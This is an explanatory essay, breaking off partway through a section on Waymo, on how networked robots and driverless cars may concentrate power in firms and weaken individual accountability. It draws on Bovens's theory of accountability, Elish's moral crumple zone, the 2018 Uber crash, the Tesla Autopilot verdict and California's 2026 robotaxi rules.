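# How embodied, networked AI systems could concentrate power in corporations and institutions and weaken individual accountability

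## Embodied, networked AI, power and accountability

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a car, a warehouse robot, a drone or a system of cameras. It is networked when the machine stays connected, after its sale or installation, to a central operator that can collect its data, change its software or send it commands. Examples include sidewalk delivery robots, driverless taxis and many newer tractors. The connection gives a company or public agency continuing control over machines that other people own, work beside or walk past. Critics worry that this shifts power toward the firms and states that run these systems, and that when a machine injures someone, the people who made the relevant decisions will not be held accountable.

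Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede in *Embodied AI* that the term is partly a marketing technique for setting recent products apart from ordinary robotics. But newer machines do differ from conventional robots. A conventional factory arm welds the same seam on the same line, and when engineers improve it, the improvement mostly stays in that factory. Newer machines increasingly run on shared models, so one trained program can serve many bodies and many tasks. For example, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and predicts movement commands one after another, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. An improvement or a mistake in such a model can reach every machine that runs it.

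The machines also send back recordings, which a company can pool to train its next version. Two Chicago customers who sued Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics in October 2026 allege that the companies do this with video and sensor data from deliveries, according to La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*. Both companies deny collecting biometric data, and Coco says the data it shares is navigational. Neither side disputes that the robots collect data during deliveries, only whether it includes biometric data on faces and hands.

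Over-the-air updates and remote assistance also connect the company to the machine. With an over-the-air update, the maker changes a robot's software remotely, so the robot may behave differently from one day to the next. With remote assistance, a person elsewhere helps a machine that still makes its own final control decisions. If that person drives the machine directly, this is called teleoperation.

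It is easy to overstate how much embodied, networked AI is already in use. Companies installed 295,045 industrial robots in China in 2024, or 54% of global demand. But Liu (2026) warns in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* against reading such figures as a count of machines with general, reusable models. He writes that direct data on the deployment of those machines remain thin.

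### What power and accountability mean

Power is the ability to decide or change what others can do, whether or not they agree. A manufacturer that can switch off a farmer's tractor has power over the farmer even if it never does.

The standard definition of accountability, which is narrower than the everyday one, comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, because without them an actor is only volunteering information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency as accountability.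 A robot company could publish its collision figures every month without being obliged to explain them to anyone.

Writing about European institutions, Bovens argues that anyone who tries to hold a large organisation to account soon faces the problem of many hands, a phrase he takes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. So many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to single anyone out. Committee members draft a rule and leave before it takes effect, and their successors apply it without having chosen it. The organisation's conduct is then, in his words, the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A court can treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that it doesn't have to work out which employee did what. Bovens thinks it morally more adequate to judge people on their actual contributions, but that takes far more investigation. For embodied, networked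 AI, individual accountability means holding to account the identifiable people who made the decisions, not merely whoever was closest to the harm.

Many people contribute to a piece of software, which makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible for a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 1996 analysis of this "many hands" problem by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who also co-wrote the paper. It finds the problem at several levels. No single employee controls all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, and one program depends on others. In a machine with a body, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the code, the hardware or the interface between them failed. Machine learning makes the problem worse because a firm may start from a model that another company trained, which many people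 also helped build. The paper still describes tracing such harms as a technical challenge that engineers can address.

Accountability can weaken in three ways. Outsiders may be unable to identify the people who made a decision. The nearest person may take the blame instead, a pattern that the researcher Madeleine Elish named the moral crumple zone. Or the injured person may know whom to blame but be unable to get the records or a hearing. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a different problem, a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible because no one had enough control or knowledge.

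### A delivery robot knocks someone down

Suppose a delivery robot is traveling along a sidewalk at dusk when a parked scooter blocks its way. It backs up to go around the scooter and hits a woman passing behind the robot, breaking her wrist. The details that follow are also hypothetical.

The model developer trained the vision software that picks out people in camera images, and it licenses the same software to several robot makers. Its engineers knew from their own tests that the software missed more people in poor light. They did not know how many cameras this robot had or where it would drive. They controlled the training data and the warnings that came with the license.

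The robot maker chose the cameras, fitting only one at the back, and wrote the code that turns the model's output into movement. A week before the collision, it sent an over-the-air update that doubled the reversing speed, because the robots were taking too long to get clear of obstacles. Its staff had tested the change in daylight. No one had more direct control over how the robot moved than the maker, though none of its employees were within a hundred miles of the sidewalk.

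The fleet operator runs two hundred of these robots and cannot change their code, but it chooses the streets, the hours, and how many robots each remote assistant must watch. Two people had already complained to it about robots backing into them in the evening. It could have kept the fleet indoors after sunset, but it would have lost the dinner trade.

The remote assistant, who works in another city, was watching fifteen robots when she got a message that this one was stuck. She had a few seconds to respond, with no rear view and only a yes-or-no button. She looked at the picture from the front camera and approved a detour, and the robot's own software then put it in reverse.

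City officials issued the permit after checking an insurance certificate and a speed limit, and they received a count of collisions each month. They did not know about the update. They could withdraw the permit, which was a powerful but blunt measure.

The operator had the complaints but could not change the reversing speed, while the maker could change the speed but had not seen the complaints. A simple duty to pass complaints up the chain might have prevented the injury, so this is a poor example of a responsibility gap, but it illustrates the other problems well. The maker may be unable, or unwilling, to say who approved the update. The assistant's click is logged with a name and a time, so it is the easiest entry to blame. The injured woman has only the logo on the robot's lid to go on, and the company may overwrite the video before she finds a lawyer. Even if the operator's insurer pays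 for her wrist, the decision to double the reversing speed could stand without anyone asking who made it.

A lawsuit in Arizona is similar. Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in September 2023 when, she alleges, a Starship Technologies robot crossed in front of her, reversed and knocked her to the ground. Her lawyers are suing Starship and an unnamed remote operator. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* reports their claim that the operator either failed to step in or actively steered the robot into her path. Their pleading both versions suggests that outsiders can tell little about who was in control. Starship blames her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, according to KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck, injured by a food delivery robot* (2026), and a jury is due to hear the case in February 2027. No court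 has yet found any of these claims true. In Austin, another robot company, Avride, has also pleaded that the injured person's negligence was a cause, US 105 reported. Defendants in ordinary traffic cases routinely plead this, so the two companies' responses are weak evidence that the use of robots in particular shifts blame onto the nearest person.

### Control upstream, harm downstream

Liu, who directs embodied-AI work at a research institute in Shenzhen, gives a structural reason why the companies that update robots are removed from the people the robots affect. Embodied AI depends on several layers: computing power, models, robot hardware, the integrators who fit machines into a workplace, and the channels through which customers get them. Control can gather in the upper layers even when many small firms run the machines at the bottom. If six competing delivery fleets in a city all run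 the same model, the market looks healthy, but one supplier's decision affects every robot in those fleets. The injuries, lost jobs and complaints all fall on people who have no dealings with that supplier.

Liu admits that layers alone are not new, since older automation also had manufacturers, suppliers and integrators. He thinks the separation between where control sits and where its effects appear is distinctive, because regulators and courts built their procedures around a single firm, product or sector. As a remedy, he proposes that responsibility should follow control.

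The evidence for concentration is stronger for AI infrastructure and foundation models than for robots. Liu cites the OECD, which found high concentration, barriers to entry and switching costs in markets for AI infrastructure, and a warning from Britain's competition authority about control over foundation models. Extending this evidence to robots is Liu's own inference, which is reasonable, and he acknowledges its limits. Most general-purpose robots have not got past laboratories, trials and first sales, so he calls economy-wide scale effects "a structural potential", and nobody has yet observed them. Robots also need capital, safety certification, maintenance and fitting to each site, all of which slow down any firm that hopes to expand as fast as software does.

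Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into physical ones (malicious or accidental injury), informational ones (surveillance, false information), economic ones (job losses, inequality, the concentration of power) and social ones (bias, unclear liability, lack of transparency, unhealthy attachment to machines). This puts power and accountability under separate headings, although in the delivery case the same update channel affects both. When they compared policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain, they found a significant lack of frameworks for power concentration, whether for classic robots, autonomous vehicles or software agents. Their claims about the risk itself are mostly conditional, such as that deployment "could" speed up the consolidation of economic and political power. They focus on civilian uses, which leaves out the police and the military, where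 concern about states is greatest.

### Five claims, and the case against them

The argument that embodied, networked AI systems concentrate power and weaken accountability consists of five claims, any one of which could be true even if the others were false.

- Pooled data favors large firms. The company with the most machines in use gathers the most recordings, trains better software on them and so wins more customers. The claim would fail if firms sold or shared their data widely, or if more of it soon stopped helping.
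- Makers keep control after sale, because the channel that delivers a safety fix can also remove a feature or stop the machine.
- Operators hold the evidence. Whoever runs the fleet stores the logs that an injured person would need to prove fault. Documentation is patchy even in health care: among the 93 care systems in the review *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), 24 either had no identifiable governance mechanism or came with too little information to tell. That counts what researchers wrote down, and a hospital may have rules that no paper describes.
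- Users and governments become dependent. Perlo and colleagues expect productivity advantages to tie customers to the owners of the machines. Dependence takes time to show. Serve delivers for more than 670 Chicago restaurants, as CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported, but human couriers still work the same streets, and the city's pilot program lapses in May 2027 unless the council extends it.
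- Machines replace people who could refuse. Workers can strike, and a guard can decline an order. Perlo and colleagues argue that employers who need less human labor will respond less to it, and they cite one recent case in which labor still had leverage, a dockworkers' union that successfully challenged port automation.

However, a robot's sensors can provide unusually good evidence of what happened. Starship gave police the robot's video in the Perez case, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026); a bicycle courier would probably have had no video. Governments can also require companies to keep such records. Perlo and colleagues point to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires makers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but criticize its inconsistency with the EU's AI Act, which sets a minimum of six months. Records help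 accountability only when someone outside the company can demand them, which is the point of Bovens's distinction between transparency and answering to a forum.

Power may also become less concentrated. The robotics companies Physical Intelligence and Unitree have released open-source resources, and if capable robots become cheap, a small clinic or a family farm could own one and modify it without asking permission. So far, though, the market for sidewalk delivery robots is consolidating, according to a city consultant cited in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*

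The strongest objection to the claim that networked AI weakens accountability is that it leaves fewer parties to sue. Thousands of human drivers and couriers each have their own habits and their own insurance, or none, whereas a fleet has one owner and a correction can reach every vehicle overnight. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on this by making one entity, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally liable while a car drives itself. An injured person then has a solvent defendant and doesn't need to work out who among the many people involved was at fault. Responsibility is still spread among many people inside the company, and whether anyone examines their individual roles depends on the regulator or the court.

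## The 2018 Uber test-car death and who was blamed

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo testing Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed her. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Five years later, she became the only person convicted over the death.

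### What the software did

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's log and footage of the driver. The timings below come from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
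|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, in the car's path | One-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert to the driver, plan for a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions. Herzberg kept walking across the road, but after each reclassification the software treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's test-driver training included motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers.

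By the time the software detected a coming collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in such cases, so that it would not brake hard for false alarms. The driver got no warning during that second. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after the wait, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The alert sounded a fifth of a second before the car struck Herzberg, and Vasquez may not have heard it.

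The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo did this because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. But when the British firm Thatcham Research repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed the frequency of its radars to end the interference.

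### What the driver did, and what Uber had done about it

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where investigators concluded she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged events, but the tablet's data showed she had not touched it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

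The NTSB also strongly criticized Uber. Until the autumn of 2017 the company had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two. Uber had a camera pointing at each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video. In the video they did watch between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had won a performance award.

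Psychologists have long known that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and that they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. The NTSB called this automation complacency and concluded that Uber had not taken it seriously enough. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no background in safety management.

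The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address their complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there (she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood); and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Arizona did not require a company to apply before testing with a person in the car. Federal officials asked developers for safety reports but did not require them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, at a time when 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators make the reports compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona examine each company's safety plan before allowing tests.

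Uber had to explain itself in detail to the NTSB, but the NTSB does not assign fault and cannot punish anyone. Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. By Bovens's definition, this is only part of accountability, because the explanation must be linked to consequences.

### Who faced charges

Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver. The same month, Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state.

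The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final findings on Uber's safety management, Polk announced that there was no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation. Her letter gave hardly any reasoning. She returned the question of the driver's liability to the local office and advised the police to get an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would have seen that night.

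A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Allister Adel, the Maricopa County attorney, reasoned that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to control the vehicle safely. Vasquez's lawyers disputed the account of her phone use, saying she had been checking Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the show played on another. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors never charged Uber or any of its managers or engineers.

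Negligent homicide is a much easier charge to bring against one driver on video than against a company where many people contributed to each decision. Uber had a reason for the pause before braking, for switching off the Volvo system and for using a single driver, and a defense lawyer could present each reason as sensible. The combination was much harder to defend, but the public record does not show that any one person at Uber decided on it.

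### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the nearest human can protect an automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, an operator with limited control over it takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The paper opens with the case of Vasquez, whom prosecutors had not yet charged when Elish wrote it.

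The idea grew out of Elish's research with Tim Hwang on the history of lawsuits over aviation autopilots. Autopilots took over more of the flying during the twentieth century, but pilots remained legally responsible. Federal rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. Certification has a similar effect. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover itself causes a crash, only the pilot is left to blame.

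Elish's main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots wrongly pulled the nose up. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and at one point the pilots were pushing in opposite directions. At the steepest angles the stall warning went silent because the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and it came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators cited the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training as well as the crew's mistakes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

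The paper describes a similar case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. News reports blamed human error, though the control room had no direct gauge of the water level and managers had put up with faulty filters for weeks.

Elish does not claim this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer, and the technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned. Elish argues that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicized accident and when they appear to have had a chance to step in. The argument is more about public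 perceptions of blame than legal liability. Because it rests on a handful of chosen cases, it can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

The Tempe case fits the prediction about timing very well, because the police chief was leaning toward blaming the driver before the NTSB had published anything. It fits the definition less well. The Air France pilots were confused by their instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and a working brake pedal, and she was breaking a rule from her training. Monitoring a car that rarely fails is hard, but that did not force her to turn on a television show. If her inattention were excused entirely, it is hard to see what a safety driver would be responsible for.

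So Vasquez deserved most of the blame she received, but others deserved blame that they did not receive. A second employee in the car or the Volvo's own braking might well have prevented the crash. When Uber ran a simulation with software it had improved by September 2018, the car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber had already caught 18 people using phones, so it had good reason to expect a distracted driver, yet it still made one driver's attention the main safeguard in an emergency. Elish's concept is better at explaining why prosecutors ended up with a single defendant than whether that defendant was guilty.

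### How people divide blame between drivers and cars

In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* that tested whether people tend to blame the human. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One drove, and the other monitored and could override. The researchers varied whether a human or a machine held each role.

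In some stories only one driver made a mistake, such as when the primary driver was on a safe course and the monitor swerved into the pedestrian. Participants then put more blame on whichever driver had erred, human or machine. In other stories the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene, so both were at fault, as in Tempe. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might under-react to faults in automated cars, and suggested that national safety rules would set standards better than lawsuits.

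In a 2021 experiment by Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, participants blamed an automated car more than a human driver who made the same mistake, even when the situation was difficult. This seems contrary to the previous finding, but the two are compatible if people are stricter with a machine that drives alone and more lenient when there is also a careless human to blame. That would matter a good deal for cars with no driver to charge. But all of these participants were judging short, invented stories, whereas a real jury would have heard days of testimony on how a company designed its product.

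### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had been standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

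McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that in August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, which left McGee with most of the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

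The car's data helped the plaintiffs argue at trial that the crash involved more than a man reaching for his phone. It showed that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. *The Washington Post* reported after the verdict that Tesla had said it could not find the key record. The newspaper said a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. In October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned the company over conduct she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to Electrek. Uber had handed its data to a federal investigator, while these plaintiffs depended for evidence on the company they were suing.

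Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to $200 million in punitive damages against a company that the jury found less responsible than the driver. Punitive damages, however, punish a defendant's own conduct, which can be reprehensible without being the main cause of a crash. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned the court against making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry.

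The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The effect of such a cap depends on which compensation the court counts. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million. Three times the full compensation of about $129 million, which includes McGee's share, is far more than the jury awarded.

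The plaintiffs told the appeals court that jurors had heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and denied any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

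Two cases cannot establish a trend toward holding the maker responsible, and Vasquez's conviction and the Tesla verdict also differ in many ways. Vasquez was an employee testing an experimental system, and McGee was a customer using a product on sale to the public. The criminal court had to decide whether Vasquez was guilty, while the Florida jurors could divide fault by percentage. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury ever divided fault in that case. Even in Florida, the driver got about twice as much of the fault as the company, so the verdict is no evidence that people have stopped blaming the human first. It does show that jurors will assign the maker a substantial share when they see how the system was designed and sold. However, the judgment is against Tesla as a company, and the jury did not have to identify anyone there who made those decisions.

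Further verdicts would help, but Tesla has settled most of its other Autopilot cases. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California that killed the driver of a Model S when the car, on Autopilot, hit a fire truck, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge had already allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misled buyers. The settlement spares the family a trial and years of appeals, but no jury will decide how much of the death was Tesla's fault.

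## Driverless taxis in California and who answers for them

In 2025, police in San Bruno, a city just south of San Francisco, stopped a car that had made an illegal U-turn and found no one in the driver's seat. The car belonged to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. "Since there was no human driver, a ticket couldn't be issued," the police department said at the time, according to Jacobs in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

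California had already enacted a law for such cases, Assembly Bill 1777, on September 27, 2024 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 1777*, 2024). It left much of the detail to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits that driverless cars need. The DMV adopted its rules on April 28, 2026, and the parts on traffic violations and emergencies took effect on July 1.

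### What the police and the DMV can now do

An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the officer records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the license plate, and confirms that the car was driving itself. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to a company employee who comes to the scene. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority because the driving looked dangerous.

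The DMV can respond to an incident by demanding video, sensor data and the software's steering and braking commands. It can also ask the company to identify every similar incident, explain the causes and say which software version the cars were running. An officer who stops a human driver learns only about that driver, but a fleet's cars share software, so the DMV has good reason to treat one car's bad U-turn as evidence of how the others might drive.

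An odd weakness of the procedure is that, after a traffic stop, the rules make the accused company responsible for passing the notice to the DMV. The officer has to send the DMV a copy only when there was no stop. A company that withheld a notice would be breaking the rules and could lose its permit, but someone would first have to discover that it had withheld the notice.

If the company cannot fix the problem, the DMV can restrict its permit by ordering it to run fewer cars, avoid certain areas or types of road, operate for shorter hours, or put a person back in the vehicle. The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before suspending the permit altogether, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints,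 conducts the hearing, so the agency is reviewing its own decision at this stage.

The other new duties concern emergencies. A San Francisco power outage had left Waymo cars stalled in intersections, and officials in Austin, Texas, reported that a Waymo car had blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. Companies in California must now staff an emergency telephone line and answer within 30 seconds. Police and firefighters must be able to reach a person just as quickly through a voice link in the car. That person must be able to immobilize the car, move it as directed or let the emergency workers move it.

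Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which tells a company to keep its cars out of a defined area for a set time. The company has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. The rules set no deadline for the last car to leave, although Jacobs describes the two minutes as the time allowed to get the cars out. Even so, a fire captain can now clear an entire company's cars from a block with one message, which no official can do with human drivers. In this respect, central control gives public authorities, as well as the company, more power over the fleet.

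### Whether a notice is as good as a ticket

When the California DMV adopted the rules, it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that police could now "cite" companies for moving violations. But unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice a company receives brings no fine and no points on a driver's license, which a California driver can lose after collecting four points in a year. Under the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), a notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute that the violation happened.

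Critics complained that the bill did not specify what would happen to a company that received a notice or failed to report one, according to Land Line, a trucking magazine. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version described graduated sanctions, but the Legislature left them out of the final law. The DMV has since added similar sanctions to its own rules, so the complaint is now only partly right. But the DMV decides whether to use them, and no set number of notices triggers a penalty.

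Parking tickets go to a car's owner, so the city can issue them without finding a driver. According to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, and the company had to pay $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. Waymo therefore pays a fine when one of its cars blocks a loading zone, but may only have to do some paperwork when one runs a red light.

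Copying the ticket would not necessarily have served California better. Waymo could pay thousands of ordinary fines without changing anything, as its parking record suggests, whereas losing access to a city or a type of road would hurt its business. A notice is therefore weaker than a ticket for any single violation but potentially much stronger when violations repeat. It does less for individual accountability, because a ticketed driver must personally pay or contest the charge and nobody at Waymo has to do either. The rules come closest to holding individuals accountable in the permit application, where whoever completes a plan or report must sign it under penalty of perjury.

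### Cruise and the video

All of this depends on companies telling regulators what happened. In October 2023, Cruise, the driverless taxi company that General Motors controlled, failed to do so.

On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which braked but hit her too. The human driver fled. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to get the car out of traffic after a minor collision, so the car pulled forward toward the curb with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

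Cruise's first public account focused on the human driver, who had caused the collision, and the video it showed reporters ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video in those meetings without pointing out the dragging at the end. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and the staff still did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

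The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the first stop. It heard about the rest from another government agency, asked Cruise for the complete recording and received it on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV everything on October 3. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to show the full video and did not find that anyone had intended to deceive regulators, though it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The firm was working for Cruise, so its findings deserve some caution. But even if they are right, Cruise let officials leave a meeting about a woman's injuries without making sure they knew how she got some of them.

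The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. The fines were small, at $112,500 from the state commission that licenses paid rides, $1.5 million from NHTSA and $500,000 in a federal criminal case. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

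Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other senior people the next month. Prosecutors announced no charges against any of them, whereas the test driver in Tempe was convicted. Losing a well-paid job is a real consequence, but Cruise chose whom to dismiss, and none of the nine had to defend their conduct before a public body. So by Bovens's definition, the executives were accountable mostly to Cruise, even though the company itself had to answer to a forum.

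The DMV's 2026 rules deal with much of this. Giving the DMV incorrect or misleading information in any submission, or failing to answer its questions on time, is a ground for suspension. The DMV can also require a company to turn over video and a description of everything that contributed to an incident. Each car must carry a recorder that stores sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. But the events Cruise failed to disclose happened after the first impact. Although a regulator can ask for later footage, the rules do not guarantee that the recorder will have kept it.

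The California DMV has also chosen to ask companies for less information in some areas. A company applying for a permit has to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency explained that it wants a description of how the evidence supports the argument, but not all of the evidence, which can be technical and voluminous. It also dropped the requirement for companies to report every time a test car switched out of self-driving mode, a change that industry commenters had wanted. The DMV reasoned that the old reports counted routine and precautionary switches and were of little use for judging safety. That is plausible, and the new rules do add reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilized cars, but the company still makes the first judgement about which evidence matters.

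### Waymo's remote staff and the school buses

With Cruise gone, Waymo became the dominant driverless taxi company in the United States. Its cars have no drivers, but people help them remotely. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified that some of these people work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance. They do not drive the vehicles," he told Senator Ed Markey, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*.

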